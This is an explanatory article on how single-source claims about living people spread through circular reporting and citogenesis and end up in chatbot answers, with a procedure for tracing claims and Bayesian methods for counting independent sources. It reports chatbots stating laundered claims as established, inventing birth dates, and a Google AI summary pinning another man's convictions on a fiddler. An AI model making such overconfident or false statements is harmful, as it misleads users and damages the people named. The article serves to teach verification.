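# Single-source claims about living people and how they become AI knowledge

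## How one unverified report comes to look like many

A single-source claim is one that every known report traces back to the same original source. Such claims are common in writing about people. Suppose a local newspaper reports that a town councillor once went bankrupt, two news sites rewrite the story, and an online encyclopedia cites the news sites. Someone who looks up the councillor then finds four publications in agreement, although all the information came from the newspaper. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini also draw on all four publications, because they run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. They often present their answers as fact.

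The root source of a claim is the earliest source, from which later reports took it. It can be excellent (a court judgment) or worthless (an anonymous forum post), so a single-source claim may well be true, but it lacks an independent check. Independent sources learned of the claim separately, so an error in one need not appear in another. Two passers-by who each saw a collision are independent. If only one saw it and told the other, interviewing both still yields one observation.

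In circular reporting, other outlets repeat one source's claim, so several sources seem to confirm it. Forged documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger circulated among intelligence services this way in the early 2000s, and people who received the same story through several channels took the repetition for confirmation. Citogenesis is circular reporting through Wikipedia, in which the press copies an unsourced statement from the encyclopedia and an editor then cites the press report to support it. Citation laundering is a broader term for a weak claim gaining credibility as increasingly respected publications cite it, whether or not it returns to its original source. This can happen by accident, or a publicist can plant an item on an obscure blog, wait for a newspaper to quote it, and then cite only the newspaper.

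### The four steps of citogenesis

Randall Munroe coined the word in xkcd's *Citogenesis*, a web comic of November 2011, as a pun on cytogenesis, the formation of cells. Munroe had met the problem at first hand. According to explain xkcd's *978*, an entry in a reader-written guide to the comic, Munroe had complained four years earlier that a character's supposed name, "Barrel Lad", seemed to have started in a Wikipedia article and then turned up elsewhere. The comic's own example is a deliberate falsehood, that the physicist Steven Chu, then the US energy secretary, designed the scroll lock key on computer keyboards. It goes like this:

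1. Somebody types into Wikipedia, with no source, that Chu designed the key in a college project.
2. A rushed journalist, writing up Chu's testimony to Congress, checks Wikipedia for background and drops the key into the article as a passing description.
3. Surprised readers check Wikipedia, see the claim there and flag it for review. An editor searches the web, finds the journalist's article and adds it as a citation.
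4. Other writers, slightly more careful than the first, see a claim with a real reference and repeat it. Editors cite their articles in turn.

Only the first person in this chain makes anything up. The readers who flag the claim are right to do so, and the editor finds a real publication to cite. The mistake comes in step 3, when the editor doesn't check whether the journalist had a source for the key other than Wikipedia. By the end of step 4, the article may have a dozen references that all trace back to one anonymous edit. The oldest reference is newer than the sentence it supports, which would reveal the problem, but the finished page doesn't show when each sentence was added.

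Munroe chose a detail that few readers could dispute. As explain xkcd points out, most people have seen the key, but hardly anyone knows where it came from. A false claim that Chu had been president would quickly be corrected. (After the comic appeared, readers vandalised the Wikipedia articles on Chu and the key to make the joke come true.) Small biographical details are also hard for most readers to dispute, and false ones about several real people have spread through the same loop of copying and citation.

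### Two routes into a chatbot's answer

A chatbot can state a fact because its model learned it in training or because the system just fetched a page containing it.

The training route begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word over huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that no statement in that text is labelled true or false. The model would learn from a sentence about Chu and the scroll lock key in the same way as from a sentence about the boiling point of water. Training produces numerical settings, the model's parameters, and no index connects them to the pages that shaped them. The provenance of a claim, meaning the record of where it came from and who passed it on, is therefore lost by the time anyone asks a question. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) lists recovering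 it among the open research problems. Methods exist for estimating which training data influenced an output, but somebody still has to turn those estimates into usable references.

The second route is retrieval. When someone asks a question, the system runs a search and gives the model text from some of the results. The model then writes its answer from that text, usually with links. This makes the claim easier to trace, since a reader can open the link. But the link leads to whichever page the system fetched, which in the councillor's case would probably be one of the rewrites.

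A reader often cannot tell whether an answer came from the model's memory or a live search. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) summarises earlier audits that found search-equipped chatbots answering from internal knowledge without a live search. When memory and a fetched page disagree, which one the model follows depends on things that have little to do with the truth. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models with statements that contradicted what they had memorised, such as the capitals of countries. Larger models tended to stick with memory. Models also tended to do so for subjects that appear often in text, although this effect vanished in two of the larger models. Rewording the question could by itself change a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points. If the general pattern holds for people, a fetched page would count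 for more when the subject is obscure, because the model has little memory to set against it. However, this is a guess that extends findings about facts such as capital cities to biographies.

### The step after the comic's last

Chatbots of this kind add a fifth step to the process in Munroe's comic, which predates them. A model draws the claim from the accumulated references and rewords it, without the citations a reader would need to trace it. Someone publishes the model's text, and the next writer or model then finds one more page supporting the claim.

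The restating is the best-measured part of this process. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models sets of five web pages about invented subjects. In one set, every page dates the founding of a place called Veramoor to 1204, and every chain of citations ends at one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, answered that the date was widely documented, while Claude Opus traced it to the guess. Over 100 such sets, seven of the models presented the weak claim as established in 29 to 96% of cases. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in 5% or fewer. Those five also accepted most of the matched claims that did have independent records behind them, so they were not simply refusing to commit. Among the six models with the highest rates, 79% of the answers that treated a claim as established appealed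 to agreement between sources, counting pages that shared one origin as if they were independent.

Another of their experiments shows that a model can recognise a claim's weak origin and still lose that information in a single summary. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised 97 of the 100 weak origins. The researchers then had it answer from its own written briefing, without the original pages, and 76 of 100 answers called the claim established. Every subject in these tests was fictional and every page showed whom it was citing, which real pages often do not, so the percentages don't show how often laundering happens on the open web.

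A good deal of model-written text already appears in sources that people cite. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) covers 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detection program Pangram classified 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles and found that 7 disclosed the use of AI. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that more than 5% of new Wikipedia articles contained passages that a model had probably written.

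Chatbots then cite such pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions on politics, health and the environment, and found that about 16% of the pages they cited were AI-generated. AI-written pages can be accurate, so none of these counts measures false claims. The newspaper and chatbot audits are also not fully independent, because both relied on Pangram and a systematic fault in that program would affect both. However, an outside test cited in the newspaper study found that Pangram wrongly flagged only 0.08% of human writing.

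In early 2024, as an experiment, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called "bixonimania". According to Smithsonian Magazine, the team published two blog posts and posted two fake studies on a preprint server, which hosts papers that have not been peer reviewed. Within weeks, Futurism reports, Gemini and ChatGPT were discussing the condition as real, and peer-reviewed papers later cited the fake studies. Whether the researchers who cited them found them through a chatbot or an ordinary search, anyone who now checks the condition can find it in the peer-reviewed literature.

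### Laundered claims, inventions and mix-ups

When a chatbot makes a false statement about a person, what a search for the source will find depends on how the error arose. People tend to call every false statement by a chatbot a hallucination, which is too broad a term for anyone who has to deal with such an error.

A forum user posts that Marrowby once ran a ferry aground. A shipping newsletter repeats it, a regional paper quotes the newsletter, and a chatbot states it as fact. This is a laundered claim. It has only one source, the forum user, who may have been guessing. Jiao and colleagues rightly distinguish this failure from hallucination, since the claim might be correct and the model did have a source, though a weak one. The model's error is asserting the claim more firmly than that source justifies.

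Now suppose someone asks where Marrowby trained, and the chatbot names a naval academy in Poland, though no document connects Marrowby with it. This is an invention, a false statement that no source contains. OpenAI reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong, when asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the company's researchers. The company partly blames the way developers grade models, since a guess sometimes scores a point and "I don't know" never does. Developers can reduce inventions. On one test of short factual questions, an older OpenAI model declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time; a newer one declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time, with nearly the same share of right answers.

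Finally, a court fines a dentist, also called Ilse Marrowby, for tax evasion, and the chatbot reports that the harbour pilot was fined. This is a mix-up, a true or reported fact about one person attached to another. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) sampled 500 names at random from the Wikipedia pages that list people and things sharing a name, and each name matched 4.6 entries on average. Models asked for a biography under such a name could write paragraphs made up entirely of true statements, but about different people. Wikipedia lists only subjects that its editors consider notable, so the number of namesakes is far higher.

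Counting independent sources is a good defence against a laundered claim, but not against a mix-up. Five reporters may have watched the dentist's case in court, and their reports would be independent and accurate, but about the wrong Marrowby. One kind of failure can also lead to another. If a website publishes the invented line about the Polish academy, that page becomes a root source, and the next chatbot to repeat the line is passing on a laundered claim.

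### Why living people are a special case

Most living people have very little written about them, so a false statement about a harbour pilot may be the only thing a search returns, while thousands of pages would contradict one about a head of state. Scarcity also makes language models more likely to invent facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* proves a result about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from patterns in the text. It applies to calibrated models, which give statements probabilities that match how often such statements are true. Under certain conditions, such a model's chance of inventing an arbitrary fact is close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training text, even if that text contains no errors. Further training can lower the rate, but facts about private people normally appear only once.

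Reports also go out of date. Prosecutors drop charges, appeal courts overturn verdicts, people leave jobs and marriages, and the later event often gets less coverage than the earlier one. A model that learned the earlier report in pretraining keeps it until a developer retrains the model or retrieval brings in something newer. Even a published correction may not change what a chatbot says. When the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims circulating online, several gave misinformation both before and after it had written about the claims.

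False claims can harm living people. In 2025, a Google AI summary falsely attributed another person's criminal convictions to Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler. The information concerned someone from Newfoundland, according to Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler*. The Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a MacIsaac concert it was due to host. MacIsaac said he was worried for his safety, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1316* records that Google amended the search results after the error came to light.

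## Tracing a claim to its first appearance

By 2014, the Associated Press (AP), Sports Illustrated and dozens of local news sites had wrongly named Joe Streater among the players who fixed games in the Boston College basketball scandal of 1978–79. Streater had left the college early in 1978, before that season began. Ben Koo, the editor of the sports media site Awful Announcing, had read several of these articles, and wrote in a review of an ESPN documentary on the scandal that the film left out one of the players involved. A former member of the team emailed him to say that Streater hadn't been there that year. Koo was sceptical because so many articles disagreed, but he spent a couple of hours checking. His checks, with a few additions, make a procedure that works for most claims about people.

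### Fix the wording and find the earliest date

The first step is to write down exactly what the claim is, including whom it is about and when, because it's easy to end up tracing a similar fact that is true. Streater played 11 games for Boston College in the 1977–78 season, but the claim is about the following season. Naming the season lets a researcher check the claim against a team roster. The college's media guide doesn't list Streater for 1978–79.

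A lost word or a shared surname can also misdirect a search. *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*, an essay on Gwern.net about claims that vanish when traced, follows a saying attributed to Horace Walpole, an 18th-century politician. It advises being interested in one thing profoundly and a thousand other things well. Hugh Walpole, a novelist who died in 1941, wrote the original, which ends "as well" and so recommends curiosity about a thousand subjects rather than mastery of them.

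Once the wording is fixed, the next step is to look for the claim's earliest dated appearance, using search engines that filter by date, newspaper archives and scanned books. The earliest result shows only that the claim existed by then. An older one may be in a local paper that nobody has digitised, and publishers sometimes put a new date on an old page when they update it. Koo found no report linking Streater to the scandal before 2008, which on its own would prove little about events thirty years earlier. An omission is stronger evidence when the writer had every reason to mention the person. Henry Hill, who paid the players and later named them in Sports Illustrated, didn't name Streater, and neither did a 1996 article in the college's student paper.

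A long gap between an event and its first report is itself a reason to doubt the report. The Victorian science writer Dionysius Lardner supposedly said that passengers on fast trains would suffocate. The Gwern.net essay finds no good source for the remark and concludes that somebody probably made it up in 1980.

### Find the edit

If the claim is on Wikipedia, the page's edit history can usually date it to the minute. The "View history" tab lists every saved version with its time and the editor's user name or, for older edits by people who weren't logged in, an IP address. A researcher can find when a sentence was added by checking a version from the middle of the list, then the middle of the older half if the sentence is there or of the newer half if it isn't, and so on. A page with 1,000 versions takes about ten checks, and free tools such as WikiBlame automate the search. If editors have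 removed the sentence and put it back, the search may land on a later insertion, so it's worth checking earlier versions too.

The edit then shows whether the sentence came with a source. On 12 August 2008, an anonymous editor added Streater's name to the article on the scandal in five places and changed almost nothing else. The article was then about fifteen months old, and its first version had listed a book on the case, court documents and coverage from the Boston Globe. Edits from the same address later removed information and references, and the article carried a banner dated September 2008 for citing no sources. The first version was more useful to a fact-checker than the current one, because it listed the documents that could have shown the error.

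An edit history can't show who was typing or why. The IP address in the Streater case belonged to a charity's network in Massachusetts, and Koo never learned the person's identity or motive. The history also doesn't always show where a sentence first appeared, because editors copy text between articles and translate it from other language editions.

Wikipedia also hides the edit histories of deleted articles from ordinary readers. For *Hoaxpedia*, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024) collected 311 hoax articles but could obtain edit histories for only 164. They recovered the text of deleted pages from the Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of web pages. The archive may also have earlier versions of news articles that a publisher has rewritten or taken down. An archived copy is good evidence of what a page contained on the day it was captured, but the first capture may come months after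 publication.

### Compare the dates

The next step is to compare the date of the edit with the date of every article that Wikipedia cites for the claim. An article published after the edit can't have been the editor's source. Slashdot's *Sacha Baron Cohen Wikipedia Entry Creates Circular References* reports that an anonymous user added a false statement that the comedian had worked at Goldman Sachs, and three days later The Independent published the article that Wikipedia came to cite for it.

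In 2014 an anonymous editor wrote, falsely, that the comedian Dave Gorman had taken a career break to hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. When somebody questioned the claim, the evidence offered was an article that The Northern Echo, a regional newspaper, had published that September, after the edit. Gorman denied the story on television in November 2016.

Knowing the day a claim appeared isn't always enough to trace it. In February 2009, as news spread that Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg would become Germany's economics minister, someone added a false "Wilhelm" to the many forenames on his Wikipedia page. Dozens of newspapers and broadcasters repeated it within hours, as The Irish Times' *German political names take long and short routes to power* recounts, and the mass-circulation daily Bild printed it on the front page. Someone removed the name from Wikipedia, and someone else then restored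 it, citing one of the press stories, according to Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009). To work out the order of events, a tracer would need the hour of each edit and each article.

Even when a claim clearly appeared on Wikipedia first, the journalist who repeated it may have had another source. In the Guttenberg case there is little doubt that journalists copied Wikipedia, because the prankster confessed. The Local, an English-language news site, quotes the anonymous editor's account, which appeared on a German media criticism blog the day after Bild's front page. iMediaEthics reports that Spiegel Online, which had printed the name, admitted "insufficient research" but also blamed time pressure and the manipulation of Wikipedia. Most traces end without a confession and can establish at most that copying is the most likely explanation.

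### Follow the articles back

An article older than the edit could be where the editor found the claim, but the article needs a source of its own. So the tracer reads each article to find the person or document it relies on, then goes to that source.

Tracing a claim to its first appearance usually reveals fewer independent sources than there seemed to be. ESPN, Yahoo and The Seattle Times all ran the same AP story naming Streater, and dozens of newspapers and television stations ran one syndicated slideshow. The AP sentence naming Streater gives no source. Sports Illustrated had published Hill's account decades earlier and could have checked its own archive. Koo concluded that the error started on Wikipedia. The dates and the lack of any earlier report make that very probable, though Awful Announcing has no statement from the AP about where the AP writer got the name.

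A chain of citations can be long and include reputable sources without containing any evidence. In 2012 a group of British students edited Wikipedia to say, falsely, that one of them, Alan MacMasters, had invented the electric toaster in 1893. A year later one of the group added a biography of the supposed Victorian inventor, illustrated with a photograph of himself that he had doctored to look old. Newspapers, museums, government bodies and several books repeated the story, and Wikipedia editors then cited some of these as sources. MacMasters was also on the Bank of England's list of 989 eligible names for the £50 note. The inventor never existed, so none of these citations can have led back to a document from the 1890s.

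Nobody noticed for ten years. In July 2022 a 15-year-old boy, according to IFLScience, looked up the inventor after a teacher mentioned him. He spotted that the photograph was fake but didn't realise that the rest was too. Someone who read his Reddit post took the matter to Wikipediocracy, a site run by critics of Wikipedia, where people worked out that the entire biography was invented.

Accounts of the hoax differ on when it began. Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* dates the prank to 2011, while others give 6 February 2012. Wikipedia deleted the biography but kept its article on toasters, so a researcher can settle the date from that article's edit history. The hoaxer has said that other editors added many of the later embellishments. Sentences on a single page can therefore come from different original sources, so each needs its own trace.

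### Ask someone who would know

Koo wrote to David Porter, an AP journalist who had published a book about the scandal. Porter had seen Streater's name linked to the scandal over the years and was "mystified". Nobody from that time was left in the college's athletics department. Koo tried to find Streater through the college and its alumni groups but couldn't.

People are the best authority on harmless details of their own lives, so there is little reason to doubt Gorman about a hitchhiking trip. Their denials of accusations are less reliable, because people deny true accusations as well as false ones. The former player's email mattered because Koo could check it against a roster and a table of statistics that existed long before the dispute.

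Asking a writer where a claim came from is worthwhile too, but memory is unreliable. The Gwern.net essay gives an example. In 1981 a writer named Hamblin attributed spinach's reputation for iron to a misplaced decimal point. Sutton, who traced that story in 2010, concluded that Hamblin had taken it from Reader's Digest, and Hamblin agreed. Four years later Rekdal pointed out that the magazine had printed the story eight years after Hamblin did, so it could not have been his source.

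### Signs of laundering

Few people have time to run the whole procedure on every claim, so it helps to know which claims most need it. In the Streater case, the clearest sign was the lack of any report before the edit. Another sign is odd wording that several sources share. Wikipedia and The Northern Echo both wrote that Gorman hitchhiked around "the Pacific Rim countries", which isn't the obvious way to describe a trip. Copied mistakes are also a sign, because when several writers misspell a name or garble a title identically, some of them probably never saw the original. However, two reporters may also share a phrase because both took it from a court judgment or a press release, which may be a reliable source.

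Laundered claims also tend to appear as background, in a subordinate clause or a slideshow caption, with nobody vouching for them. An honest report of an event usually mentions somebody who saw it or a document that records it.

Hoaxers can also plant supporting mentions. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) examined how often other Wikipedia articles had mentioned a subject before it got its own article, comparing genuine articles with hoaxes that had lasted at least a month and drawn regular readers. Where a hoax had an earlier mention, that mention came less than an hour before the article in 24% of cases, compared with under 5% for genuine articles. Users who weren't logged in had written 45% of the first mentions of hoaxes, compared with 19% for genuine articles. The researchers suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers themselves, although they couldn't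 prove it. A tracer who finds a second Wikipedia article supporting the first should therefore also check when the supporting sentence was added.

### Checking an AI answer

A chatbot's answer about a person needs the same treatment, but it may contain the errors described earlier (laundered claims, inventions and mix-ups), so three quick checks should come first.

1. **Does any cited page contain the claim?** Open every link and search the page for the person's name. If the claim isn't there, the model may have invented it or drawn it from training. The page may also have changed since the system fetched it, which an archived copy can sometimes reveal. A search for the claim's own wording comes next, since failing this check doesn't make a claim false.
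2. **Is the page about this person?** A matching name is not enough. Look for at least two other details that fit, such as age, home town or occupation. Google's false summary about the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac would have failed here, because the convictions belonged to someone from Newfoundland and MacIsaac comes from Cape Breton.
3. **Does the page rest on direct knowledge?** The writer should have seen the event, read the official record or spoken to someone who had. If the page merely passes on what others have published, the trace starts from there.

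Suppose a chatbot repeated the false claim about Streater and linked to the AP story. The answer would pass the first two checks, because the story contains the claim and is about the right Joe Streater. Only the third check would catch the error. Confirming that the link supports the sentence shows that the chatbot copied the claim accurately, but not whether the AP was right.

An answer that passes all three has one source with direct knowledge. That source can still be mistaken or lying, and a second link helps only if it leads to an independent source.

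### How long false entries last

The anonymous edit that named Streater lasted more than six years. Wikipedia's defenders point out that false edits rarely last. Haase, in a German essay on the encyclopedia, argues that many people see every change, that anonymous edits get particular attention and that only subtle vandalism is a danger. The Streater edit fits that exception because it was only a few words in an article that otherwise looked sound.

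In the largest count of Wikipedia hoaxes, now ten years old, Kumar and colleagues collected 21,218 articles that editors of the English Wikipedia had deleted as hoaxes after a volunteer's first check, known as patrol. Editors flagged 90% of them within an hour of patrol, 92% within a day and 96% within a month. About one in a hundred lasted more than a year. But a hoax that survived its first day had an 18% chance of lasting at least another year, and that chance rose the longer the hoax lasted.

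Careful reading alone doesn't seem to protect readers much. In another part of the study, people had to pick out the hoax from a pair of articles without searching the web or following links. They were right 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The fact that a page has stood unchanged for a long time also doesn't show that anyone has verified it. In the edit histories that Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke recovered, edits to hoaxes clustered at the start, when volunteers check new articles, and at the end, when editors debate deletion. In between, the hoaxes had less than a fifth as many bursts of activity as genuine articles on similar subjects.

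We can learn little from these figures about claims like the one about Streater. Kumar and colleagues counted whole articles about things that don't exist. They left out false facts in otherwise accurate articles because Wikipedia has no way to tag a single fact as false, so they had no list to study. Yet such facts are the usual problem for living people. New articles go through a patrol queue, while a few words added to an old page may get far less scrutiny, so single false facts could well last longer than the hoaxes in the study.

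The one-in-a-hundred figure, about 212 articles, also counts only hoaxes that somebody eventually found. If another 1,000 had passed their first year undiscovered, the true share would be about 5.5%. Nobody knows the real number. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) repeats the 1% but takes it from the 2016 paper, so the two papers provide only one measurement.

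Lists of known citogenesis cases, such as the one Wikipedia's editors maintain, are even less use for estimating a rate. They leave out undetected cases and don't record how many claims were checked. They also favour people and stories that attract attention. Of the cases here, one came to light through an insider's email, one through a confession, one through a comedian's television show and one through a bad photograph. A false claim about a harbour pilot, with no publicity or insider to expose it, would probably never make the list. Input calls the prevalence of citogenesis practically impossible to know, which is a little too strong. Researchers could draw a random sample of sentences about living people from Wikipedia and trace each one. This would be slow because a single name took Koo a couple of hours even with a tip from a former team member, and some traces would end without an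 answer.

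## Counting the independent sources behind a claim

Tracing where each report came from makes it possible to calculate their combined weight. Ten reports can be worth no more than one. The same calculation works when it is unclear whether an outlet copied a story or found it independently.

### Bayes' rule for news reports

Take the town councillor who, according to a local newspaper, once went bankrupt. Suppose 1% of councillors have been bankrupt. Before anyone opens the paper, the odds on the claim (the chance that it's true divided by the chance that it's false) are then 1 to 99. Suppose too that the paper would print the story half the time if it were true and one time in twenty if it were false, perhaps after a mix-up or a malicious tip. The report is then ten times as likely if the claim is true. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule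 for revising a probability in the light of evidence, uses it like this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each independent report

The prior odds are the odds before the reports, and the posterior odds are the odds after them. One report raises the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. Three independent reports raise them to 1,000 to 99, or about 91%. But if the second and third papers copied the first, they would have printed the story whether or not it was true. Their likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at about 9% no matter how many more copies appear.

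A likelihood ratio of 10 is low for a good newspaper. If the reporter had read the court file, the report might have a ratio of 1,000, which would raise the probability of the claim to 91% without a second source. A single-source claim can therefore deserve more confidence than one with two weak independent sources.

### When an outlet may have copied

Readers often don't know whether a second outlet copied. Suppose it has seen the first report. With probability c it copies the story, true or false. Otherwise it does its own reporting, and prints the claim with probability a if it's true and b if it's false. Its report then multiplies the odds by

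[c + (1 − c)a] / [c + (1 − c)b]

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, as for the first paper, and c = 0.8, this comes to 0.90/0.81, so the second report contributes a factor of 1.11 instead of 10.

| Chance that the second outlet copied (c) | Factor for its report | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 9% |

Even a 20% chance that a report was copied removes most of its value as evidence. If nine outlets follow the first and each has an 80% chance of having copied it, the ten reports together bring the probability that the claim is true to only 21%. Two reports known to be independent would bring it to 50%.

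A second report is weaker evidence when the person is obscure. Suppose a second paper would find the bankruptcy on its own only one time in twenty if it were true, and one time in two hundred if it were false. A report known to be independent would still multiply the odds that the claim is true by 10. But with a one-in-five chance of copying, that factor drops to 1.18, because the second paper is now much more likely to have copied the story than to have found it separately.

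### When repetition does add something

The formula assumes that a copying outlet is as likely to repeat a false claim as a true one. But if an outlet checks a story before repeating it, its report is some evidence that the story is true. Suppose an outlet checks every claim it sees elsewhere, then prints 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Its report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the councillor's probability from 9% to 29%.

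A check adds a new source only if it could show that the claim is false. A reporter who finds the bankruptcy order in the court register has a new source, probably a better one than the first newspaper. Calling the first newspaper's informant doesn't add one, because the informant will probably repeat the same story whether or not it is true. An unanswered call to the councillor doesn't add one either, although the article may mention it.

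Readers usually can't tell whether an outlet checked a claim before repeating it. Suppose one rewrite in ten involves a check, and a check stops nine in ten false claims and no true ones. Then 91% of false claims still get through, and a rewrite raises the odds that the claim is true by a factor of only 1.10. An outlet's reputation is an unreliable guide to whether it checked, because a respected outlet may investigate its own stories thoroughly and still run agency copy as supplied, as several did with the AP's false claim about Joe Streater. A sensible default is to give a repetition almost no weight unless the article mentions a document, a witness or a detail that the first report lacked.

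### The effective number of sources

Statisticians have a shortcut for turning a pile of related reports into an effective number of sources:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of reports and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Ten reports count as ten independent reports when r is 0, as 1.8 when r is 0.5 and as 1.2 when r is 0.8. Adding reports soon stops helping because the result can never exceed 1/r, so even a thousand reports count as less than two when r is 0.5.

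The formula comes from averaging measurements. If ten people estimate the size of a crowd and their errors are correlated, it gives the number of estimates with uncorrelated errors whose average would be equally accurate. It assumes that all the estimates are equally reliable and equally weighted, and that every pair has the same correlation. News reports rarely meet these assumptions. Suppose a newspaper and eight outlets that copied it report the bankruptcy, and a tenth outlet reports it from the court file. Of the 45 pairs of reports, 36 are perfectly correlated and 9 are uncorrelated, so the average r is 0.8 and the formula gives 1.2 sources. This is fewer than the two root sources because a plain average counts the newspaper nine times and the court file once. Anyone who has traced the reports should count the root sources directly. The formula is more useful when the reports can't be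 traced but past errors give some idea of r.

### Niger and Curveball

Intelligence analysts, who judge sources as part of their job, have miscounted too. In late 2001 and early 2002 the CIA received three reports about a deal for Niger to supply uranium to Iraq. All three came from one foreign intelligence service, widely reported to be Italian, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the sale. France had also concluded that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Niger.

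The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the documents as forgeries as soon as it reviewed them. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that its three reports were based on the forgeries, and it withdrew the reports. According to a Senate report quoted by Talking Points Memo, the US government learned in March 2003 that France had based its initial assessment on the same documents, so the French conclusion wasn't independent either.

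Separate intelligence from 1999 had made the story more convincing by confirming one report's claim that an Iraqi ambassador was arranging a visit to Niger. But a forger can build a false story around a real trip, so the visit was weak evidence of the sale.

The British evidence is harder to count. An official review led by Lord Butler found that Britain had intelligence "from several different sources" that Iraqi officials sought uranium from Niger in 1999, and called it credible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium*. Those sources may not have been independent of one another. The British claim also differs from the one in the forgeries, because Iraq could have sought uranium in 1999 without signing the contract they described. The CIA decided in June 2003 that without the forged documents it no longer had enough evidence to conclude that Iraq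 had pursued uranium abroad.

Curveball was the code name of an informant who described mobile factories for biological weapons in Iraq. American intelligence agencies had judged that Iraq could have such weapons, but in October 2002 they stated that Iraq "has" them. The Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that this conclusion was based almost exclusively on Curveball. The National Security Archive notes that the CIA had his information only indirectly. Nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about the doubts about Curveball, and he presented the claims to the United Nations in early 2003. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence of a mobile weapons programme.

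A second informant had also reported mobile laboratories, but the CIA's operations staff and a foreign service judged him a fabricator soon after his first debriefing in February 2002. Even if a fabricator's account isn't copied from another source, it adds no evidence, because he would tell the same story whether or not it was true.

Analysts' expectations also mattered. The analysts had underestimated Iraq's biological programme before the 1991 Gulf War and didn't want to do so again. Someone who already thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true needs only one report with a likelihood ratio of 10 to reach 91%. That update is correct, but much of the confidence preceded the report. A single accusation against a person with a bad reputation can seem well supported for the same reason.

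### Detecting copying from shared mistakes

Tracing thousands of sources by hand is too slow, so computer scientists have tried to detect copying from the content alone, in a field called truth discovery. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, give two examples of the problem: a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

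Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), treat shared errors as much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, just as a teacher would suspect two pupils who gave the same unusual wrong answers. In their main test, they assumed that a source working alone is wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers and that a copier copies 80% of its entries. With these figures, their equations multiply the odds of copying by only 1.2 for each true answer two sources share and by about 400 for each shared false answer, and divide them by 5 for each disagreement. Two newspapers that both give a German minister's first name as Karl-Theodor therefore provide almost no evidence of copying, but if both add the false "Wilhelm", they almost certainly share a source.

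The difficulty is that finding the copiers requires knowing which answers are false, and finding the false answers requires discounting the copiers. Dong and colleagues solve this by repetition:

1. Estimate how likely each pair of sources is to be linked by copying, allowing for the possibility that any shared answer is true or false.
2. Count the votes for each answer, giving less weight to sources that probably copied.
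3. Provisionally accept the answer with the most votes.
4. Use the accepted answers to re-estimate the copying, and repeat until the answers stop changing.

A suspected copier still gets part of a vote because it may have checked some entries or added its own. Suppose three sources agree, each pair has a 40% chance of being linked, and copiers copy 80% of their entries. The first source gets a full vote, the second gets 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the third gets 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.46. The total is 2.14 votes, close to the 2.08 found by working through every possible pattern of copying.

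Their small worked example has five sources listing the employers of five researchers. One source is right about everyone. Another is wrong about three people, and two more copy from it, so a simple majority vote gets three of the five wrong. At first the method assigns a high probability of copying to nearly all sources that agree, even 87% for two that share only correct answers. After one round of provisional answers, that figure falls to 18%, while the probabilities for the real copiers stay high. The method ends with four correct answers. On the fifth, the inaccurate source and its copiers still get a combined 1.25 votes for a false answer, against one vote for each of two other answers. A fuller version that also gives more weight to accurate sources gets all five right.

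For a realistic test, the researchers tried to work out who wrote each book in 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, and checked the results for 100 books against their covers. Majority voting got 71 right, discounting copies raised this to 83, and also weighting stores by accuracy raised it to 87. A vote among only the ten most-copied stores would have been right 58% of the time, so being copied often was no sign of accuracy.

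### Where automatic detection fails

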